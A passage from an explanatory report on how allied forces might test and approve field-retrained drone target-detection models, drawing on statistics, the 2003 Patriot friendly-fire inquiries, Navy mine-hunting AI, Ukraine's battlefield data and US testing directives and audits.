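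The effective sample size depends on r, the correlation between frames from the same pass, which testers have to estimate from the results. If r is 0.1, the 6,000 frames give as much information as about 550 independent frames, and if r is 0.9, as much as 67. The formula also assumes that the 60 passes are independent. If they show only six vehicles, ten times each, the effective sample size is lower. If each vehicle gives the same result on every pass, the data set amounts to only six independent cases.

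If the detector misses nothing, the results don't vary and testers cannot estimate r. The cautious choice is then to count passes rather than frames. Sixty passes without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below about 5%, whereas 6,000 independent frames without a miss would support 0.05%. Passes are also closer to what a crew cares about, which is whether the drone found the vehicle in time.

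### Decisions in a simulated strike

A simulated strike can test whether an image reaches the right officer, whether that officer has the authority to approve an attack, and how long approval takes. It provides little evidence about what the officer would decide if the weapon were real.

Nobody dies in a simulation, so testers cannot tell from one whether real stakes would make an officer more cautious or quicker to attack. In combat, an officer who approves an attack on a bus kills its passengers, and one who hesitates over a real launcher may lose soldiers. Fear of killing the passengers encourages caution, while fear of losing soldiers encourages speed. An officer may also study an image more carefully in front of visiting officials than on the fortieth alert of a night shift.

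Live fire solves only part of this problem. Firing a real missile at an empty hull tests the weapon and the safety procedures, but the officer still knows nobody is inside.

Organisers can make the decision harder without endangering anyone. They can put buses among the targets, run the task through the night, and let a late approval cause simulated losses in the officer's own unit. As in the simulator tests described earlier, a failure would still be stronger evidence than a success.

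### A trial that could support a claim about field retraining

The three allies could design a trial to test a specific claim. For example, they might claim that after one night of retraining on B's images, version 2 finds at least 90% of launchers at a place it has never seen and misses fewer than 10% of the tanks that version 1 found.

Kass warns that if a unit uses its old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second, it may find more targets on the second day because the operators have had practice. A trial that flies version 1 on Monday and version 2 on Tuesday has the same weakness, and the weather may also change. Both versions should therefore process the same video, so that the light, angle and camouflage are identical.

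The trial could run as follows:

1. The allies write down the versions, sites, measures and pass marks, and give them to a referee from outside the project.
2. Crews photograph launchers at the first site. Engineers label the images, retrain overnight and freeze version 2, recording how long each step takes.
3. At a second site, which appears in nobody's training images, drones make 46 launcher passes and 61 tank passes amid civilian traffic. Crews move and hide the vehicles again between passes.
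4. Over the following days, C receives new models from B without warning and decides whether to accept each one. The referee has planted faults in some of them.
5. A red team, which plays the enemy, hides vehicles, builds decoys, jams radios and tampers with shared data. It sees the detector's results every evening so that it can adapt.
6. The referee reports the outcome of every planned flight, including those that never took off.

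The trial needs 107 passes, based on the same kind of calculation as the earlier sample sizes, and allows one missed launcher and two newly missed tanks. If each pass takes ten minutes, three drones can complete them all in about six hours. But in a trial this small, a detector that really finds 95% of launchers would fail the launcher test about two times in three, so allies with more time should fly more passes and allow more misses.

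Before the first flight, the allies would also agree what each result means.

| Result at the second site | Agreed conclusion |
|---|---|
| At most 1 launcher missed and at most 2 tanks newly missed | The trial supports the claim for version 2 in these conditions |
| At most 1 launcher missed, but more than 2 tanks newly missed | The trial supports only the launcher part of the claim, and engineers investigate forgetting |
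| More than 1 launcher missed | The trial does not support the claim, whatever happened with the tanks |
| Too few valid passes | No conclusion |

If the detector helps to steer the drone, processing the same video with both versions is an incomplete test, because the drone might have flown somewhere else under version 2 and filmed different vehicles. The allies should therefore also fly the drone separately with each version, in random order, with crews who don't know where the vehicles are.

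The unannounced models test whether C's release gate works. C might receive eight over two weeks, four of them with faults such as labelling trucks as launchers. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 256 chance of judging all eight correctly. C would meet far fewer faulty models in service, so this test measures whether its checks can catch a fault. The seeded faults described earlier for operators are a better test of vigilance. None of the faulty models should control a weapon or an aircraft near people.

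The red team comes last because its tricks would make it harder to tell what retraining had changed. The Department of Defense recommends such adversarial testing but warns that assumptions about an enemy's behaviour may not match real threats. A red team from a fourth country, with no stake in the detector, might be less likely to hold back.

Reporting every failure matters because leaving some out can change the result. If the allies plan 60 flights, lose ten to broken links and succeed on 45 of the other 50, they can report a 90% success rate, although only 75% of the planned flights succeeded. Records also need to outlast the trial. McCue notes that historians of the US Navy's exercises between the world wars found that much of the information had been lost or never written down.

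### Adding simulated drones

Few forces can fly 100 drones for a trial, so testers may combine real drones with simulated ones, as the British Army plans to do in 2027. The Department of Defense calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real equipment in real places, virtual means simulated systems that people often operate, and constructive means systems that exist only as computer models.

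In a mixed trial, the real and simulated parts make up for each other's weaknesses. According to Kass, a constructive simulation can replay the same battle with one thing changed, which makes causes easy to isolate, but critics doubt that it resembles combat. Field experiments resemble combat most closely but seldom include repeated trials. In a mixed trial, an operator could supervise six real drones and 94 simulated ones while testers vary the number of alerts or cut half the links, without risking a collision.

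Testers also need evidence that the simulation is accurate. *A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation* (Willis, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) sets the same requirements for any combat experiment: its designers must be able to detect a change, isolate its cause and relate the result to real operations. To meet the last requirement for a simulated swarm, testers must compare it with real flights. They could set aside some live flights that the programmers have not seen, use the simulation to predict the results, and compare the predicted missed vehicles, false alarms and radio delays with the real ones.

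A simulation needs to match the variability of field results as well as their average, and the Department of Defense advises comparing both. Suppose a real swarm and a simulated one each produce ten alerts in five minutes, and each alert takes an operator 15 seconds. In the simulation, the alerts arrive evenly and the operator handles each one as it comes. In the field, they all arrive together when the swarm reaches a village, and the last waits more than two minutes. An operator who did well in the simulation could therefore lose control in the field.

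Retraining can also make the simulation out of date, because version 2 makes different errors from version 1. The Department of Defense suggests running the actual software inside the simulation where practical. For a detector, this works only if computer-generated images cause the same errors as camera images. Testers can check this by modelling a place they have already filmed and running the detector on both sets of images.

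Kass warns that people often play differently against computer opponents. Operators should therefore not be able to tell which drones are simulated, or they may stop worrying about those.

### Whether war leaves time for this

A commander might object that a two-week trial is useless if the enemy changes its camouflage every three days. Official guidance supports part of this objection. The Department of Defense lists, among the risks of testing systems that learn, that overly burdensome methods can cause delays and that an enemy can exploit weaknesses in a force that could have used learning but did not. The National Academies conclude that the US Air Force's traditional process, which finishes developmental testing before operational testing begins, does not work for AI.

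A force can test its retraining process before a war or away from the front, then give each new version of the model a short check in the field instead of repeating the whole trial. The National Academies expect forward units to need their own computers and trained staff to retrain and retest models, because links to a home laboratory may be too slow.

Even if the retraining process has been tested, each new version still needs the short checks before it flies. The 107 passes all tested one retrained version, so they count as a single case when judging whether retraining reliably produces good versions. Fourteen good versions in 14 days, even if the updates were independent, would support only a claim that retraining succeeds at least about 80% of the time, so as many as one version in five could be bad.

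Forces can also save time by combining evidence. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes Bayesian methods that combine data from manufacturers' tests, developmental tests, simulations and operational tests. But results from earlier versions still need the caution described above.

Testers can add some of the rigour with almost no effort. They can write down pass marks in an hour, run two versions on the same video without extra flights, and report failed flights honestly. Even the faster American purchasing route described in DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* requires a test plan to state the system's configuration, the users, the mission, the environment and the main data that will support the result.

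The second site and the red team take the most time, so a force in an emergency will probably drop them first. It should then limit its claim to the terrain it has tested and to an enemy that has not yet adapted, and keep checking as the terrain and the enemy change. The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after fielding in any case, because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear before then.

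## Records from operations and accidents

If a detector causes a fatal error once in 20,000 flights, almost any trial a force could afford would include too few flights to reveal it. Operational records cover far more flights, flown against enemies who choose their own tactics and by crews whose mistakes can kill. But in war nobody has a list of true vehicle positions to check the detector's output against, as testers can on a training area. Crews may not notice or report errors, and the organisation that publishes the results often owns or sells the system.

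### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot used programmed rules and did not learn, but the official inquiries show how identification, automation, crew training and links between allies can fail together.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into a Patriot crew's firing on a Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The crew's radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft with IFF (identification friend or foe), an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had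 about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. Most have a close counterpart in the shared detector.

| What went wrong in 2003 | Comparable failure with the shared detector |
|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado matched them | The launcher class is so broad that it includes ordinary trucks |
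| The battery had not loaded one set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used | One nation's drones miss an update that its allies have loaded |
| The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about | A damaged camera sends poor images without a warning |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | A crew loses the link that carries corrections from its allies |
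| Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at identifying false alarms | Operators practise approving detections but not rejecting them |
| The return route did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were | Planners send friendly trucks through an area that armed drones are searching |

A reply from the Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the launch. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The encrypted IFF had passed a ground check before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Similarly, a retrained model can pass its release checks and still fail in flight if the equipment around it develops a fault.

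According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, and found no negligence. The British board listed that fault as one of eight factors, so repairing the transponder alone would have left the other seven in place.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The military investigation found that two Army batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain the misidentification. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection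 of accounts of AI failures. A force that retrains its detector every two days would release about 300 new versions in that time.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated Patriot's performance in the war. It concluded that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", although its members had briefings from the manufacturer and several military investigations.

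Patriot's two shootdowns of coalition aircraft were common as a share of its engagements but very rare as a share of coalition sorties. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives a friendly-fire rate of 18% of engagements, which matches two out of 11 if the other nine are the Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The rate per engagement is the better guide to how far a crew should trust a decision to launch, while the rate per sortie is the better guide to how dangerous it was to fly. At the rate per sortie, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had less than a 5% chance of including a shootdown.

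Exercises had nevertheless revealed one of the causes. The Defense Science Board says that IFF had performed poorly in many of them, and it was puzzled that nobody had made a robust fix. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a July 2003 Army briefing, which also says that too few aircraft were identified in earlier exercises and tests. A trial too small to measure the rate of accidents can still expose a weakness that leads to them, but this helps prevent accidents only if someone acts on the result.

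The Defense Science Board also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, friendly aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

### Faster updates for underwater mine hunting

Software that recognises targets in images has long had trouble with new surroundings. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes the systems of the 1980s and 1990s as sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. The best-known recent American programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning. The US Navy's Project AMMO is more relevant to field retraining because its main purpose is to update models quickly.

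The US Navy's underwater vehicles use sonar to search for mines, and a model that works over sand may fail over rock or debris. To update a model, operators used to have to take the software out of a vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later, according to Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology (Taylor, 2024). The Navy now sends new models remotely when a vehicle surfaces. In 2024, the Marine Corps major who led the project told Bloomberg that deployment took less than a week.

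The companies that sell the software make similar claims. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* says that retraining fell from 12 months to six days, and deployment from six months to six days. A Domino case study gives two weeks for each. The accounts may refer to different dates or define the steps differently, but a buyer could not tell which figure to use for planning. Latent AI, another supplier, claims a 97% reduction and quotes a statement that the project demonstrated its updates with "multiple international partners".

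All these figures come from officials who ran the project or from its suppliers, and they measure speed. Much of the original delay came from moving software between vehicles and engineers, so a shorter cycle is evidence of better delivery but not of better testing. DIU's Navy lead also told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time taken to search the sea floor, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors. Bloomberg reports no figures for how many mines the models find, how often they raise false alarms, or whether an updated model still recognises older mines, so its report doesn't show whether the faster searches leave more mines behind.

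The question became urgent in 2026, when the US Navy began clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* that the Navy had awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. A Domino executive said that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. This was a forecast, and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. The software also lets the Navy monitor models' performance in the field and identify failures, so the Navy may already have some of the missing figures.

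Two separate searches can give an estimate of how many mines an enemy has laid. Suppose an underwater vehicle finds 12 mines in a channel. A ship with different sonar then searches the same water and finds ten, eight of which the vehicle had also found. The vehicle therefore found 80% of the mines the ship found. If it also found 80% of all the mines, there are 12 / 0.8, or 15, and it missed three.

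This method works only if the two searches miss mines for unrelated reasons. If five more mines lie buried where neither sonar can detect them, there are 20 in total and the vehicle found only 60% of them. The Navy could reduce this problem by hiding practice mines in the channel, including buried ones, and counting how many the vehicle finds.

### What Ukraine's battlefield data can show

Ukraine trains drone and targeting models on images from its current war. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes Avengers Labs, a platform with five million labelled frames. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, which keeps adding new ones.

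Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying that Ukraine's images came from "tens of thousands of combat flights". If five million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight supplied 100. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same flight, the five million frames would provide about as much information as 99,000 independent frames. This is a fiftieth of the total, but hundreds of times more than the equivalent of 119 independent frames from the trial of 60 vehicle passes described earlier.

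In August 2026, the ministry said that a system trained on these data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time". It did not explain how it measured this. If an area contained 1,000 enemy vehicles, and drones filmed 500 of them, analysts marked 400 in the video and the software found 280 of those, it would have detected 70% of the marked vehicles, 56% of those filmed and 28% of all those in the area.

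| Compared with | Vehicles | Share that the software found |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that analysts marked | 400 | 70% |
| Vehicles that drones filmed | 500 | 56% |
| All enemy vehicles in the area | 1,000 | 28% |

Only the last row matches the words "all enemy targets", but measuring it would require the enemy's own list. The ministry more likely compared the software with its analysts. If so, the figure leaves out every vehicle that both the software and the analysts missed.

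The ministry gives no false-alarm rate either. One false alarm per stream would mean more than 3,000 a day. The ministry also doesn't say which version of the model reached 70%, or whether the figure is an average over several versions.

False alarms matter more in some uses than in others. The ministry describes one use in which an operator selects a target and the drone steers itself during the final approach, and another in which the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts on it. A 70% detection rate could be very useful to an analyst who checks every result. Before using a drone in the second way, a commander needs to know how often it would choose the wrong object, which the detection rate does not measure.

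### The terms for allies

Ukraine opened its military data to its own companies before opening it to allies. In January 2026, Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* reported on the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies could train and validate algorithms. On 12 March, the government adopted Resolution No. 310, which according to the law firm Asters set up an experimental project for developing military AI. Fedorov announced access for allies the same day.

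Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed one with Britain on 24 August, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). British officials called the British agreement the first of its kind. Livingstone explains that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but that access to the platform itself was new. In September, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform.

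Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, to protect people who are still fighting. British companies must work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. These terms solve some of the secrecy problems of data sharing, because engineers can train on the images without taking copies away. They also have consequences for testing:

- A company that later retrains its model in Britain cannot rerun the old tests at home. It has to go back to the platform or build its own test set.
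- The delay means that the enemy's newest camouflage may be missing.
- If anonymising the images removes their place and date, testers cannot keep frames from the same flight out of both the training and the test set, and scores will look too high.

Ukraine could address all three by keeping a locked set of recent images, sorted by flight, and testing allied models on it inside the platform.

British results may at first provide little information about targeting. Janes reports that one of the first two projects turns fibre-optic cables into sensors and the other concerns low-power chips.

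### Why a lack of public incidents is weak evidence

An accident caused by a model update or a partner's data becomes public only if someone notices the error, investigators trace it to that cause, and a government publishes the finding. Suppose people notice half of such accidents, investigators trace one in five of those, and governments publish one in five of the traced cases. Then only 2% would become public, and after 20 accidents there would still be a 67% chance that the public had heard of none.

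The Patriot shootdowns were unusually easy to notice because friendly aircraft were missing. In the Tornado case, investigators also had wreckage, a data recorder and witnesses from two countries. A detector's failure to spot a launcher leaves no wreckage, and if the launcher then hits C's troops, C may record an enemy attack without ever asking whether the latest update caused the detector to miss the launcher.

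Findings can also take more than a year to appear. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* lists two other fatal friendly-fire cases from March 2003, for which the British inquiries took 14 and 28 months. At that pace, the findings on an accident in September 2026 would appear between late 2027 and early 2029.

Public databases of AI incidents can mislead. OECD's *US Navy Deploys AI to Accelerate Mine Detection in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) is an automatically generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it describes the award of the Domino contract, not an accident. The AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft* calls Patriot the Navy's system, although Army crews operated the batteries. Counting entries is therefore a poor way to estimate how often military AI fails.

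### A log for every update

The 2003 inquiries could establish which codes a battery had loaded and what its crew saw. For a detector that changes every two days, investigators would also need a log of which version produced each result and under what circumstances.

| Log entry | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Version, the version it came from, and the source of the new images | Did the error begin with this update or with a partner's data? |
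| Tests, results and the name of the person who approved release | Did anyone look for this kind of error beforehand? |
| When each drone loaded the version, including failed attempts | Was the drone running the version its crew expected? |
| Camera, sensor and radio faults | Did the model fail, or did the equipment? |
| The image, the detector's output and its confidence score | What did the software report? |
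| What the operator saw and did, and when | Could the operator have prevented the error? |
| What the object really was, and how anyone found out | Was the output wrong? |
| Flying hours and number of scenes processed | How common is the error? |

Most of these entries can be automatic. A 500-byte text record takes four milliseconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, so a drone can transmit one for every detection before an enemy shoots it down. The images can follow if the drone returns.

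People have to find out what each detected object really was, and they will often fail. They should then record the object as "unknown" instead of counting the detection as correct. Suppose crews check 50 of 200 detections and find that 45 are right. That is 90% of the checked cases, but the true share for all 200 could be anywhere from 22.5%, if all the unchecked detections were wrong, to 97.5%, if they were all right. If crews choose the 50 at random, instead of checking whichever vehicles are easiest to reach, the 90% becomes a fair estimate for all 200.

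A log of detections contains no misses, so someone also has to look at video in which the detector found nothing. Suppose version 2 processes 10,000 ten-second clips in a week and correctly reports a vehicle in 200. Reviewers watch a random 490 of the other 9,800 clips, which takes about 80 minutes, and find a vehicle in four. Since they watched one clip in 20, the detector probably missed vehicles in about 80 clips and found them in 200 out of 280, or 71%. With only four misses in the sample, the true figure could be between about 50% and 90%, but a second week of reviews would narrow the range. Ukraine could use this method to check its own 70% figure. The method doesn't count vehicles hidden so well that the reviewers also miss them.

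The log also allows a fair comparison between versions if the allies stagger updates. If half the drones in each district get version 2 on Monday and the rest get it on Thursday, both versions fly for three days in the same weather against the same enemy. The allies should choose at random which drones update first, because commanders may otherwise give the new version to their best crews.

The allies have to agree in advance who may read the log. The British board investigating the Tornado's loss had access to American as well as British witness statements, and it credited the US Army's cooperation for its accurate picture of what happened. If B's model contributes to an accident with C's drone, C will need B's training records, and B will have a reason to withhold them. Each ally should therefore deposit a sealed copy of its records with the others before the model version flies, on terms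 that let investigators open it after an accident.

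## Official rules, audits and the decision to release a retrained model

Each ally decides under its own rules whether a retrained model may replace the version in use. In the United States, the main rules are Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI.

The directive is due for revision, so any rule in the 2023 text may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It also notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*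 gives January 2023 as the date of the latest revision.

### When a changed weapon needs new approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires three senior officials to approve such weapons, except for some defensive and non-lethal systems, before formal development and again before fielding.

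A modified version needs both approvals again if certain features "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the new version falls outside the earlier approval. The directive lists five such features.

| Feature | Example of a change to the shared detector |
|---|---|
| System algorithms | Engineers replace the network with one of a different design |
| Intended missions | A drone that searched for vehicles will now attack them |
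| Intended operating environments | The new version will fly over snow as well as woodland |
| Intended targets | B adds the launcher |
| Expected enemy countermeasures | The new version has to find launchers under netting |

The directive does not define "system algorithms", so it is unclear whether ordinary retraining changes them. Manual 5000.101 defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when someone runs it on data. By that definition, retraining on more pictures of tanks produces a new model with the same algorithm, and a force could argue that the model needs no new approval. That argument is weaker for adding the launcher, because doing so changes the targets. But if the original approval covered "rocket launchers" in general, it may already cover this one. The wording of the first approval therefore matters as much as the size of the change. A broad approval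 requires fewer reviews than a narrow one, but it lets a force use versions that no senior official has considered.

The same detector can also fall under different rules on different aircraft. The directive does not apply to unarmed drones. On an armed drone whose operator selects each target, the detector needs testing but not the three officials' approval. An operator who tells a drone to attack any launcher it finds has not selected a target, because the directive does not count a type of vehicle as a specific target group. That drone would be an autonomous weapon. A force could retrain the detector for surveillance under the lightest rules and later copy the same file to an armed drone. To prevent this, each approval should name the use as well as the file.

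The directive also exempts exercises from the approval that fielding requires, because it defines fielding as operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". The AUKUS partners could therefore retrain models in an exercise without that approval, and a successful exercise does not mean that the officials would have given it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the approvals but not the directive's separate section on testing, so an urgent release still requires tests.

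### Testing after a change

Under a mandatory Pentagon rule, once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation). The rule has no exception for small changes, so it covers retraining, but "appropriate" could mean an hour of automated tests or a month of flying. The Pentagon's director of operational testing directs this testing. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office's staff cut to 46, about half the earlier number.

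The stated purpose of these tests is to check that critical safety features have not become worse. A new version could pass if its weapon lockout and stop command still work, even if it mistakes more buses for tanks. A force can make the tests cover such errors by listing the recognition of civilian vehicles as a critical safety feature.

The directive also calls for extra tests when a change creates a new operating state, such as a mode in which the drone follows a vehicle by itself. This works well for conventional software, where new behaviour usually comes with new code, but retraining can change what the drone recognises in each mode without creating a new state.

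The directive also encourages fast retraining. Before fielding, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible because a force needs to fix dangerous errors soon after discovering them, but each correction also changes the system and needs its own tests.

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), deals with retraining more directly. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it fits the shared detector. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its main requirements for a changing model are:

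- Test plans must state "when, how, and how often models are trained", including any training during the test itself, and the tests that follow each training run.
- The programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding.
- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. Adding to it over time is optional.
- Testers must support ways to "revert to prior versions or safer modes" if performance becomes a problem.

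The manual does not specify when a retrained model needs new tests. One programme manager could require them after every retraining and another only after adding a new class, and both would comply. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks give more advice on testing systems that learn, but they are not binding.

The programme manager must make sure that testers can access the training data, its documentation and the model's technical specifications. This requirement conflicts with federated learning, which allies may want to use. If A were the United States and B contributed this way, B's images would never leave B, so A's testers could not see them. The testing director can approve exceptions for the programmes the office oversees, but it would be better to let A's testers inspect the images at B's site.

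JSP 936, the British defence ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, gives Responsible AI Senior Officers a role in overseeing AI in their parts of the ministry. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for testing and assurance throughout an AI application's life, through NATO or national certification procedures. This means testing must continue after the first release, but it does not specify how much of it the allies must repeat after each retraining.

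### Evidence can expire without an update

These rules are easiest to apply when someone announces a change, but Richard and colleagues warn that evidence can also go out of date when no change has been declared. Their review of 240 test practices concerns AI agents that remember earlier tasks. Such an agent is a different test article from one week to the next, even if its software stays the same. A detector with fixed weights keeps no memory of past missions, so it does not drift in this way.

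Test evidence for a detector can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because the scenes it is used on change. Suppose the detector finds 95% of tanks in the open and 60% of tanks under netting. If one tank in ten is under netting, it finds 91.5% of all tanks. If the enemy later covers seven in ten, it finds 70.5%.

The detector finds 95% of tanks without netting and 60% of tanks with it, so if a share x has netting, it finds 95% − 35% × x overall. The allies' claim that it finds at least 90% therefore stops being true when x exceeds about 14%, or one tank in seven. The approval could lapse as soon as analysts see netting on more tanks than that. This condition is better than an expiry date alone because it is tied to the reason the evidence would fail. A date is still useful as a backstop, since analysts may miss the netting or something nobody thought to list may change.

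Richard and colleagues propose defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They describe fielding a system as a continuing decision, in which some of the evidence can only come from use. The American directive already moves in this direction by requiring the service that owns a weapon to monitor it and identify when a change in its design or environment calls for more tests. But under the directive, the old approval continues if nobody identifies a change, whereas an approval with an expiry date would end unless somebody renewed it.

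### What audits have found

Rules for monitoring help only if programmes follow them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a review on 14 October 2026. The GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance data.

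Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, a nonbinding 2021 memo. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.

The sample is too small to show how common the problems are among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if the GAO had chosen its ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when an official may reasonably not know the plans for monitoring. A survey of officials can show whether a plan exists, but not whether the monitoring would catch a bad update.

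The findings on staff are firmer because they describe a whole office. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised its Responsible AI Division to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials told the GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them. An expert busy with 100 projects cannot also read a test report on one detector every two days.

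Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's standard route for buying software. At each step, they checked whether the official documents gave explicit, partial or no support for what the programme needed.

The documents worked well for delivering software in stages and for general cybersecurity. They gave weak or no direction on when to retrain a model, how to manage falling performance, trace a model's history or govern its training data. Supplementary guidance covered some of this, but a programme office would have to find and interpret it alone. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing one, and changes to the documents that programmes already have to write.

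Their list of principal documents omits both Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101, so it probably overstates the gap for a military detector. The manual requires a programme to set criteria for new tests, but it leaves those criteria to each programme manager, so the main finding still holds. An office that has a day to decide whether a retrained model needs a new test must already have written the criteria into its own plan.

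### Whether one ally may rely on another's tests

If each ally repeats every test, a shared release must wait for the slowest. Relying on one another's tests would save time, and the United States has recently ordered a similar practice among its own agencies. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must use existing documentation when another American service, command or agency has already cleared a component, configuration or test result, and that they must consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of use.

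According to the Pentagon news release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk". A retrained model is arguably a new configuration, and tests are supposed to show whether it creates a new risk. A force would therefore need regression test results before it could skip the review on the ground that nothing material has changed.

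The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems and does not extend to tests by allies. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had later issued a corrected version, so the memorandum's details may also have changed. Still, an alliance could adopt the same principle and would gain a lot from it.

Suppose A, B and C each test version 2 on 100 of their own tank images and it misses none. Each can claim a miss rate below 3% from its own test. Their combined 300 images without a miss are enough to claim a rate below 1% for a mixture of the three nations' conditions. To combine their results, they only have to report honest counts for the same version of the model, without sharing any images.

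The pooled claim does not apply to each nation separately. If only C's images show snow, the allies still have only 100 images of snow, and C can claim no better than 3% in those conditions. The allies also have to confirm that they tested the same detector. They can compare hashes to check that the weights match, but if C's drones store the weights less precisely, A and B tested a slightly different detector from the one C uses.

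National pass marks may differ too. Suppose A's testers fly a drone past 60 tanks and count a success whenever the detector finds the tank at any point during the run. It finds 57, or 95%. C's crews need a detection within five seconds, and by that measure it finds 45, or 75%. If A sends C only the word "pass", C will believe that the detector meets the five-second standard, which nobody has applied. If A sends the time of each detection, C can calculate its own score in minutes. Allies should therefore exchange the results of each run, with the conditions and times, and let the recipient judge them.

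Secrecy limits this exchange, because anyone who reads a list of missed vehicles can learn how to hide from the detector. A might refuse to release the list, or release it only to a few named testers. C could then send a tester to watch A's trial, or give A a computer that tests the detector on C's own images and returns only a score.

If C's drone attacks a bus after C relied on B's test report, C remains responsible for the attack. B might still fear blame and refuse to share any results. The allies could agree that B promises only that its results are complete and unaltered, not that the model is safe. C could hold B to that promise, and B would have less reason to withhold bad results.

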